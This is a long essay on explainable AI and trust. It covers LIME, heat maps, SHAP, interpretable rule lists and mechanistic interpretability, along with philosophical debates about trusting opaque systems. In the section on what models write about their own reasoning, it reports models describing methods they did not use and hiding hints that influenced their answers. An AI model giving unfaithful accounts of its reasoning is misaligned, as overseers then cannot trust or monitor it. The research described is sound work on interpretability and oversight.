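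Near the applicant's current debt, the line stays within 3 percentage points of the network's estimate. But at a debt of £10,000, the line gives a risk of 15 per cent and the network gives 30, perhaps because the network learned that people with little debt have often never had to repay any. If this explanation led her to cut her debt in half, to £10,000, the network's estimate of her risk would rise from 22 to 30 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the formula matches the model near the case being explained, and they admit that a straight line may not fit if the model's output curves sharply even there. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

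Chance also affects the result, because the program picks the copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty. If the program had not picked the £30,000 copy in the table, the slope would have been about 3.2 points instead of 4.

LIME is most useful for detecting when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages in online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" from the messages' headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The test had not revealed the problem because the test messages had the same headers.

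*Justifiability and AI* calls LIME's output a rationalisation, partly because two applicants, Steve and Stacey, would get different formulas from the same network. That seems too harsh, because if the network responds to debt differently for Stacey than for Steve, a faithful explanation should differ too. A better objection is that the network never used either formula.

#### Heat maps

For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts that mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A program calculates this for every pixel by working backwards from the output through the layers. If the score were 3 times the brightness of one pixel plus 0.1 times the brightness of another, the gradients would be 3 and 0.1, and the first pixel would stand out on the map.

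A gradient can miss the part of an image that decided the result. Once a network's score for "tumour" has reached its maximum, darkening the suspicious patch a little more doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero. Integrated Gradients instead starts from a blank image, turns it step by step into the real one, and adds up the effects along the way. Other methods change the calculation to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards negative values on the way back through the layers.

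In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. Random weights contain no information about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised a bird should change. The plain gradient maps changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights broader regions. The maps from guided backpropagation and from a method that combines it with GradCAM stayed the same.

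In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but could only guess when shown new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that needs no training to outline the objects in a picture. The maps look convincing because people expect to find the evidence in a bird's outline.

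These older results count against particular methods, not heat maps in general. Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network. The map may still leave out most of what a person wants to know, because it shows where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

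Knowing which part of an image a network relies on is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that was picking up the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. A map of the areas the network relied on would have highlighted the word and not the lungs. Even Rudin, who opposes explaining black boxes, accepts that an explanation would have exposed the problem.

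#### What the impossibility results rule out

SHAP, another widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint bill. *Justifiability and AI* explains the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the passengers and its output as the fare.

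SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign each input a contribution to the model's output. These contributions add up to the difference between that output and the model's output for a baseline, such as an average applicant or a blank image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that methods with this property and a related one, linearity, can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model's output changes when an input changes.

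The loan example shows how this can happen. The applicant's risk is 22 per cent at her debt of £20,000 and 30 per cent at a baseline debt of £10,000. Debt is the only input that varies, so its contribution must be the whole difference, 22 − 30 = −8 points. She reads that her debt *lowers* her risk by 8 points, which is true compared with the baseline. But she would be wrong to conclude that borrowing more would help, because at £25,000 her risk is 28 per cent. Infinitely many other curves pass through the same two points, some rising at £20,000 and some falling, and the explanation is −8 for all of them.

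The proof assumes a model flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks usually are, and it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about every network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and the mistake is easy to make. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted contributions close to zero as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on the results. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The applicant could ask the lender to run the network with debts of £15,000 and £25,000.

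*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a different limit, which arises when inputs are correlated. Total debt and monthly repayments, for example, tend to rise together. Two networks trained on the same records may be equally accurate although one relies mainly on debt and the other on repayments. A faithful ranking of the inputs would then differ between the two networks, so it could not stay the same each time the lender retrains. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two inputs unranked. This matters to a lender that wants to tell the public what "the model" generally uses, but much less to an applicant who wants to know about the particular network that refused her.

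Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures. One removes the inputs named in the explanation and checks whether the output changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the second test but fails the first, because the missed payment alone still leads to refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so calling an explanation "faithful" means little without specifying the test.

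#### The defence of approximate explanations

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts most of these criticisms but argues that imperfect explanations can still produce scientific knowledge. He distinguishes the natural process that scientists study, the model that imitates it, and the explanation of the model. Critics compare the explanation with the model, but scientists ultimately care about how the explanation compares with nature, which they can test by experiment. If a heat map suggests that a pattern of cells predicts cancer, researchers can investigate it in the laboratory even if the map misrepresented the model.

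Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that an explanation need not be entirely true to provide understanding. Scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are literally false, and he thinks simplified models of a network can help in the same way. He adds that even a clear explanation and a good track record don't guarantee trust, because trusting an output is a decision to act on it, and people differ in their goals and in how much risk they accept.

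Both defences are reasonable for science, and Oh limits his to science. But no laboratory can test whether a rejected applicant's debt was the real reason she was rejected. She wants to know about the network itself, so an explanation that misdescribes it does not answer her question.

### Replacing the black box

Rudin thinks that for decisions with serious consequences, engineers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can understand from the start. She argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the rest of the time, and users don't know in which cases it is wrong.

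This argument works against explanations of a whole model, but a local explanation can be exactly right without making the model redundant. The applicant's risk would indeed be 28 per cent with a debt of £25,000, but the bank could not assess other applicants from that fact alone. Rudin's stronger point is that an explanation can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. A program might predict rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model that used race could match its predictions fairly well. Anyone who used the second model to explain the first would wrongly tell a defendant that the program rated him high-risk because he is black.

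#### A model with three rules

Rudin's main example is a complete model for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

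A program called CORELS found these rules in the Florida data that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how it works. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds them rule by rule and calculates the best score that each unfinished list could still reach. If that is worse than the best complete list so far, the program discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it. When nothing remains to be searched, it has proved that no list of the permitted kind has a better score on the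 training data.

Angelino and colleagues found the rules about as accurate as COMPAS. The accuracy of COMPAS was modest, but the rules have advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. A 22-year-old with two earlier offences can see that the second rule applied to him and would not have applied if he were 24. Anyone can also see that the model, oddly, predicts arrest for a woman of 21 with two earlier offences but not for a woman of 20 with three. A lawyer could ask a court why one year of age should make that difference, whereas a similar oddity in a large network might never be noticed.

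Short models also reduce the risk of clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 answers, so if people enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, most questionnaires will contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the three facts that the rule list needs. Many of the COMPAS mistakes may be harmless, since its maker says that most of the answers play no part in the risk score, but a defendant who cannot see the formula doesn't know which mistakes affect the score.

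A readable model can still be unfair or unwise. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rules predict arrests without identifying what causes them, and don't account for the different harms of detaining someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous. For these reasons, they say nobody should use the rules to make policy.

#### Whether readable models are less accurate

Engineers commonly assume that a model people can understand must be less accurate. Rudin calls this necessary trade-off a myth. She says that when data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well. Readability can even improve accuracy. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models,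 noticing mistakes in the records and correcting them.

For data in tables, later research mostly supports her. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when data are scarce. An additive model draws a curve for each input and adds up the values read from them, so a person can inspect every curve. The strongest rivals are generally large collections of decision trees, which are also hard to read, rather than deep networks. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that matched XGBoost, a leading tree-based program, on some datasets and fell slightly below it on others.

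Replacing a black box with an interpretable model does sometimes reduce accuracy slightly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box ranked a random pair of cases correctly 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent for an additive model. The difference of 17 pairs in every 1,000 might matter a great deal in cancer screening but hardly at all in film recommendations. The paper concludes that keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, the opposite of what Rudin advises, worked well on such data. It also reports an error that supports her caution. At one stage the researchers' software read LIME's results under the wrong label, which reversed every explanation. They caught the error and now check LIME on a model whose behaviour they already know.

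A model can also belong to a type that researchers call transparent and still be opaque to the people who use it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that many additive models include surfaces for pairs of inputs, and that these can be too irregular to compare with what experts know. Koike's version allows only simple, smooth surfaces. On six datasets it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to the more complicated ones.

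Rudin's view is much harder to defend for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself and deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful. The boldest claim that interpretable models can work for text comes from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company trained to route its predictions through a layer of more than 33,000 concepts that people can name. Each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of the next word, so its contribution can be read off exactly. The company reports that the model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, and that the penalty from the concept layer did not grow with the size of the model.

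These results, if independent researchers confirm them, will weaken the assumption that capable language models have to be opaque. But the concept layer sits near the end of the network, so it shows how much "medicine" or "sarcasm" contributed to the next word, but not how the many earlier layers detected those concepts. Part of each prediction also passes through a channel for whatever the named concepts do not cover. Steerling-8B is more transparent than an ordinary language model, but people cannot read it the way they can read a set of three rules.

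The dispute over accuracy has narrowed. For tables of meaningful facts, which include most of the data that courts and lenders use, the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims to need a black box. Rudin suggests a law forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring sellers to report how well interpretable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stronger version of the ban, under which the user of a black box would have to prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Hardly anyone could do that. CORELS can prove that no better rule list of a certain kind exists, but it can't rule out other kinds of readable model, including ones not yet invented. The reporting rule is more practical because it requires only evidence that companies can produce.

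### Working out what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is research that works out what a network computes from its internal activity. Researchers accept the network as it is and try to describe its computation in words, even when it has billions of weights.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate the model's inner layers. Its units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

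Researchers found that a language model used two parallel processes to add two numbers. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95, which was the model's answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method, and it apparently repeated one instead of reporting what it had done.

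The evidence for such maps goes beyond plausibility, because the researchers could test them by interfering with the model. Few heat maps have been tested so directly. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

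The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in successful cases it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person could need several hours to understand the analysis of a prompt of a few dozen words. Surveying every step therefore remains a problem, though a milder one. A doctor could not wait for such an analysis of each diagnosis, but a regulator might commission a few hundred before approving a system.

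Naming a feature doesn't establish what it does. Madsen and colleagues, who have a rival product to promote, object that a feature may help to reconstruct a network's activity without causing anything. They object similarly to probes, small programs trained to detect information in a network's activity. A probe can show that information about a patient's sex is present, but not that the network uses it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify the features that matter. The researchers changed the activity of 116 features in a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's figures. Those figures correlated only weakly with the features' measured importance (about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect) and didn't reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

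#### What models write about their own reasoning

Reading a model's own account would be far easier than tracing features. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can follow it without training. The example of 36 plus 59 shows that explanations a model gives after answering can be unreliable, but reasoning written beforehand might be more reliable because the model can use it to reach the answer.

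Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the written reasoning gave a different route to the answer.

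These were models from early 2025, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. Written reasoning may be more dependable on problems too difficult for a model to solve without it, because the reasoning must then contain real steps. However, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing from evidence such as its written reasoning, had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

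In a July 2026 paper, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. Anyone who relies on a model's own account will miss whatever the model cannot put into words, however carefully they phrase the question.

### Causes and reasons

Von Eschenbach wanted to know how and why a system reaches its decisions. The "why" could be a motivating reason, which the system acted on, or a normative reason, which counts in favour of the decision. *Justifiability and AI* argues that LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but give neither kind. In its example, an algorithm has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A list of weights for his age and blood pressure comes from a stand-in model, so it does not show the reason the algorithm acted on. It also gives no moral argument for treating other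 patients first.

At their best, the other methods find causes, not motives. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks, as Baier did, that trust requires good will.

For many purposes, people need to know what caused a decision. A loan applicant, for example, may suspect that her postcode decided her case. If the lender uses a readable model, it can check this with certainty. If the model is an opaque network, the lender can change the postcode and run it again, but this may miss other inputs that carry the same information, such as the name of her children's school.

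Knowing the cause of a decision can also destroy trust. *Justifiability and AI* describes a simple algorithm for allocating organs that uses only proper medical factors, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone can fully understand it. Transparency still helps, because patients are better off knowing about the car rule, but people also have to judge whether the causes they discover are acceptable.

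That judgement requires normative reasons, and sometimes these are all that people need. Carrying the 1 is a false account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, but it is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it, however the model got there. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) generalise this idea in *All you need is…. justification*, arguing that people could contest decisions more effectively if an algorithm helped them understand why its decision was *correct* than if they could see its inner workings.

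Judging a decision by its justification works when the justification settles the matter, as a proof or a sum does, but this is rarely true of loan decisions. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, and the debts are high enough to justify refusing either of them, but the lender refuses only the one from the poorer district. The lender can truthfully cite her debts as a good reason for the refusal, but she can't learn from this justification that she would have been given the loan if she had lived elsewhere.

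## The view that trust belongs to the people and institutions around the AI

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach calls explanation methods promising, but he expects that most people, such as patients and loan applicants, will usually depend on someone else to understand the explanations. He therefore proposes asking whether people can trust the whole arrangement of doctors, engineers, companies and rules in which a network operates.

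Ryan also thinks trust belongs to people, because in his view only they can be trusted. Von Eschenbach finds this too simple, because AI affects people in morally serious ways and leaves them vulnerable, and because the line between a sophisticated artefact and a person may become less clear. He prefers to leave open whether a network on its own is the kind of thing people can trust.

### What explanations leave to the experts

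Following the philosopher Carlos Zednik, von Eschenbach distinguishes explanations of *what* a system does from explanations of *why* it does it. A what-explanation describes inputs and outputs, such as a scan going in and a high score for "tumour" coming out. A why-explanation connects the result with something in the world, such as a ragged shadow on the left lung. Engineers who maintain the system may need only a what-explanation, but a person deciding whether to trust it needs a why-explanation.

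A heat map explains why a network gave its answer only if the viewer recognises what the highlighted parts form together. A radiologist may recognise a ragged shadow where her patient sees a coloured blur. But if the network relied on a texture that medicine has no name for, the radiologist sees a blur too, and she learns which pixels mattered but not why.

Von Eschenbach takes much of his discussion of the alternatives from Dahl's *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* (2018), which is about search engines and other web devices that answer questions directly. Ordinary users can't inspect these devices, because the workings are too large and complicated and the companies keep them secret. Dahl argues that users can still have four kinds of reasons to trust a device: their own partial understanding of it, expert testimony, their experience of testing it, and social vetting, in which many people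 pool their experience and judgement.

Partial understanding means knowing the details that matter for the task. A driver who knows that a car needs fuel can understand why it has stopped, even if she can't explain how an engine works. Someone who asks a web device for the height of a mountain may see that the answer came from a good encyclopaedia. Von Eschenbach objects that she is then trusting the encyclopaedia, and trusts the device only by association. He thinks heat maps work in much the same way. A radiologist who accepts a diagnosis because the map highlights a ragged shadow is relying on what doctors already know about such shadows.

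That is a good reason to accept the diagnosis, but it doesn't apply when the network has found something new. If a network predicts from a scan that a tumour will spread, and no doctor can see any sign of it, doctors can't check the prediction in an encyclopaedia.

Most people will therefore have to take an expert's word. According to von Eschenbach, a patient who does this is, strictly speaking, trusting the expert, and has no independent grounds for judging the AI. He says the same of social vetting, where a person might doubt a device but still accept its results because a group of experts recommends it. Her reasons would be mostly about the group.

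This seems to draw the distinction in the wrong place. If a good mechanic tells me my brakes are safe, I have good reason to believe something about the brakes, not only about the mechanic. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or history also comes from other people. Von Eschenbach's own definition of trustworthiness requires only a good reason to believe, not a first-hand one.

Von Eschenbach's argument is stronger when it comes to understanding, which testimony conveys less well than facts. I can learn from a mechanic that my brakes are safe without learning why. If trust requires some grasp of how and why a system reaches its results, as he argues, a patient can't get that grasp just by hearing that an expert has it.

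Social vetting, whether of people or devices, is also weaker when the vetters all rely on the same source. A hundred doctors who recommend a network because they read the same study by its manufacturer provide one piece of evidence, not the hundred they would provide if each had tested it on their own patients.

### From the patient to the technician

A socio-technical system is a technology and the people, organisations and rules through which it is built and used. Von Eschenbach includes in this system the AI's designers and programmers, its operators, the people whose data trained it, the people it makes decisions about, and the examiners who inspect it. He holds that these groups have different interests in the AI but share an idea of what the whole system is for.

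He gives the example of a network that diagnoses cancer. The patient trusts his doctor because he thinks she is expert, reliable and concerned for his good. The doctor trusts the technician's judgement of the network, and the technician "presumably" understands the why-explanations that explainable AI provides. The network can remain opaque to the patient, who deals with the whole system through his doctor. On this view, trust in AI consists of relationships among many people and cannot be reduced to a relationship between a person and a machine.

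The example describes fairly well how patients already deal with complicated equipment. Few patients could explain how an MRI scanner turns radio signals into a picture. They assume that the hospital employs somebody who could, or who can at least contact an expert.

But the chain depends on every link, so it becomes less reliable as it gets longer. Suppose the patient, the doctor and the technician each have a 90 per cent chance of judging the next link correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A hospital can reduce this risk by adding checks that do not depend on the chain, such as a second radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the network's result.

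The assumption of a shared goal is harder to accept. Von Eschenbach's list for the cancer network includes hospital administrators and health insurance companies, and he says everyone on it wants to treat disease as efficiently and effectively as possible. But an insurer may take efficiency to mean fewer expensive treatments. If it paid for a network that labelled borderline tumours harmless, the patient would be in the same position as the client whose broker bought coal shares. Everyone in the system might be competent, but some would not be acting on the patient's behalf.

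Another problem is that the technician may understand how the software produced a heat map but not know whether the highlighted tissue has anything to do with cancer. The doctor knows about the tissue but may not know how far to believe the map. They have to combine their knowledge for the chain to carry a why-explanation. It isn't enough for the doctor to take the technician's word that an explanation exists.

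### Whether AI should make decisions that need explaining

Von Eschenbach uses his proposal to answer Robbins's *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). Robbins objects to the many codes of ethics, including Microsoft's and Google's, that ask for AI to be explicable, meaning able to give the considerations behind its results. In his view, the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it.

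Robbins illustrates this with his daughter. She owes an explanation when she hits her brother, because she has hurt someone, but if she suddenly starts to dance, she can say that she doesn't know why and nobody minds. He thinks it is as odd to demand that AI be explicable in general as it would be to demand it of children. A bank's program that flags a card payment as suspicious does not have to be explicable, because the customer can confirm that she made the payment.

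A more serious case is a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By the figures Robbins cites, it was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and detected an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. He argues that it can do no harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the program. That holds only if operators keep listening as carefully as before. An operator who has come to expect alerts may assume that nothing is wrong when there isn't one.

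For decisions that do require an explanation, such as refusing a loan, Robbins describes a catch-22:

1. If a machine-learning system makes such a decision, a person must be able to check that the considerations it used were acceptable.
2. To check this, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows that can write them into an ordinary program, whose rules people can read.
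4. So machine learning is either unacceptable for these decisions or unnecessary.

The third step is the doubtful one. A lender may know that income and debts are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan and that skin colour is not, without knowing how much each debt should count. Machine learning is useful mainly because it finds these weights. People are also better at recognising a bad reason than at listing all the good ones beforehand. Nobody drawing up rules for allocating organs would think to forbid counting red sports cars, but anyone who found a program counting them would object.

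Robbins also leaves out a third possibility, that a program can learn a model people can read. The three rules that CORELS found for predicting rearrest came from data rather than being written by hand. His argument therefore works better as a case against *opaque* machine learning, and in that form it is close to Rudin's position.

Von Eschenbach replies that even a high-stakes decision can involve an opaque network, because the network does not make the decision alone. He agrees that handing such decisions to a completely unexplained AI would be wrong. But when a network reports a tumour, a doctor considers it alongside the patient's symptoms and perhaps a biopsy, and she can explain her decision to operate. If patients are justified in trusting the system that includes her, he thinks they can accept its use of AI.

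The reply works for the cancer patient because his doctor has evidence of her own. It fails if a lender's employee forwards every refusal without reading it. A human takes part in that decision too, but the only possible explanation of it lies in the network. The reply requires somebody in the system who can exercise what Robbins calls meaningful human control, the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the result.

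Robbins thinks this person should be the one who uses the system. A patient can do little with a heat map of his brain, and a loan applicant who hears that her debts are high for her income can't tell whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. Only someone who knows the field can judge that. Robbins accepts that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake or finding out what to change. Glenn Rodríguez needed an explanation to contest his miscalculated COMPAS score.

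### What the chain rests on

If the technician and the developers can't see how the network reaches its results, it is not clear what the doctor gains by trusting them. Von Eschenbach writes that deep learning may never be transparent to anyone, including experts. If so, the technician has either an explanation that may not accurately describe how the network works, or only test results. If the technician has only test results, the patient's trust ultimately depends on the network's record, which von Eschenbach regards as insufficient on its own.

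#### Koskinen's missing expert

Koskinen develops this objection for science. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which is widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific collaboration. On this view, scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them not to invent data, work carelessly or steal ideas. This is trust in the full moral sense, since a colleague who did any of these things would betray them. This trust isn't blind, because scientists document their work so that others can check it later, and reviewers criticise it before publication.

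The same view applies to instruments. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers who built it. A biologist can use a microscope she doesn't understand, provided that somebody does understand it and takes responsibility for it. She could also learn how it works by studying optics, whereas a deep network is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Koskinen concludes that a scientist who follows the chain of trust from colleague to colleague finds nobody who can take full, informed responsibility for how the network works.

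Responsibility for value judgements is part of what is missing. Suppose a team uses a network to sort a million images of cells into healthy and diseased. Classifying a borderline cell means weighing the risk of missing a disease against the risk of a false alarm. A scientist who sorted the cells herself could tell her colleagues how she treated the doubtful ones. The network's developers can choose how high a score counts as "diseased", but they may be unable to explain why the network gives a cell a borderline score.

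Koskinen also describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small round patch of jumbled colours that anyone can print. Image classifiers labelled photographs containing the patch as toasters, almost regardless of what else the photographs showed. Nobody fully understands why the patch works. Scientists would notice if a network called a seagull a toaster, but they might not notice an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible.

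One way to defend opaque networks is to treat a scientist and her network as a single agent. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of a person's mind if she uses it as fluently as her own memory. People trust scientists who don't know how their own memories work, so perhaps they could also trust a scientist who doesn't know how her network works. Koskinen replies that researchers do not accept memory so readily. Historians treat recollections with suspicion, and a scientist who has a hunch must find a justification that others can examine, however she came to it. A claim from an opaque network may have no separate justification.

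She acknowledges in a note that her argument doesn't apply when a network only suggests an idea and scientists then test it by other means. If a network proposes a new use for an old drug, for example, its opacity does no harm because the evidence comes from the trials. The same is true when a biopsy confirms a network's diagnosis. Opacity is a problem when the network's output is itself the evidence, as when a doctor prescribes treatment because a network predicts that a tumour will spread.

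#### Peters on taking responsibility

Peters (2024) points out in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that much of the AI in science consists of simple models that experts understand completely. For the rest, he distinguishes two meanings of taking responsibility for a system. It could require fully understanding every relevant step inside the system, or only being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He thinks Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which he considers far too strict.

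Peters's main example is a three-year-old boy. The boy's parents don't fully understand why he behaves as he does, and his brain is more complicated than any AI, yet they are commonly liable if he damages someone's property. Peters adds that scientists don't fully understand their own minds, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own conclusions. He also worries that developers could exploit Koskinen's view by pleading that a network is opaque, even though they chose how to build and train it.

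In a rejoinder of May 2024, which Peters quotes, Koskinen agrees that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for an opaque tool. But she says they can't take *informed epistemic* responsibility, which means being able to answer for the grounds of its results. The distinction handles the example of the boy well. His parents may have to pay for a broken window without knowing why he threw the ball, but their willingness to pay is no reason to believe his account of what happened. Similarly, a manufacturer that promises to compensate patients for missed tumours has given them a remedy, and perhaps shown some confidence in its product, but it hasn't explained any diagnosis.

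Peters thinks that developers can take epistemic responsibility too. They choose the training data, attack the network to find its weaknesses, and correct what they find. For example, they can use SHAP to identify inputs that hardly affect the results, remove them, and train the network again. Relying on SHAP to choose the inputs is risky, since Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a SHAP value near zero doesn't prove that an input is unimportant. But developers can measure how removing the input changes the results, and that test doesn't depend on SHAP being right.

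He compares the network with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports her diagnosis by pointing to protein deposits called amyloid plaques in a certain region. She adds that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her earlier diagnoses have been highly accurate. Her colleagues would accept this justification, although none of them knows what happened in her brain. An opaque network with a good explanation method could also offer a highlighted region, a description of its training and a record of its accuracy.

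The comparison is fair as long as the network highlights plaques. Her colleagues accept the plaques as a reason because medicine has independently linked them with the disease, so they can check the diagnosis without having to assess her. If the network highlights a region in which doctors see nothing unusual, its explanation has the same form as hers, but they cannot check it and can judge the network only by its training and record.

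Peters does not claim that a good record is enough. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model, he requires that the developers make sure of five things:

- the model is accurate;
- the relevant AI experts have verified and validated it;
- scientific experts have helped to design and update it;
- the developers monitor and constrain it so that it performs reliably;
- the explanations of its results are understandable, plausible, consistent, and sufficiently faithful and complete.

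Outsiders can check the first four conditions without looking inside the network. The fifth is much more demanding, and Peters leaves scientists and developers to settle what "sufficiently" means in each field. He also concedes that current explanation methods may be far from fully satisfying his conditions. So for many present systems, his account may not yet justify the trust he defends in principle.

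His most useful suggestion is that trust and responsibility come in degrees. Koskinen tends to write as if a chain of trust fails unless it reaches someone who understands the tool. But developers who know that their network doesn't use the text printed on X-rays, and that it does badly on scans from one type of machine, can take responsibility for more of its behaviour than developers who have measured only its overall accuracy. A doctor has reason to trust the first group more, even though neither group could fully explain a particular diagnosis.

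The chain therefore depends on what the developers have found out about the network and on their honesty in reporting it. Their honesty matters as much as their findings, because a patient who can't inspect a network can't inspect most of the tests either. Von Eschenbach says companies must earn people's trust themselves instead of only trying to make their AI trustworthy, and he thinks ethics-based auditing of AI should be explored further. Peters suggests independent auditing bodies could check opaque systems. He also wants developers and scientists to agree on rules for publishing the design choices behind a system and the tests it has passed.

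### What institutions let outsiders learn

For a long time it was unclear whether European law gave people a right to an explanation when a computer decided their case. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Robbins noted in 2019 that many people interpreted it as including a right to explanation, while some legal scholars disagreed.

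In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people are owed for automated decisions, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

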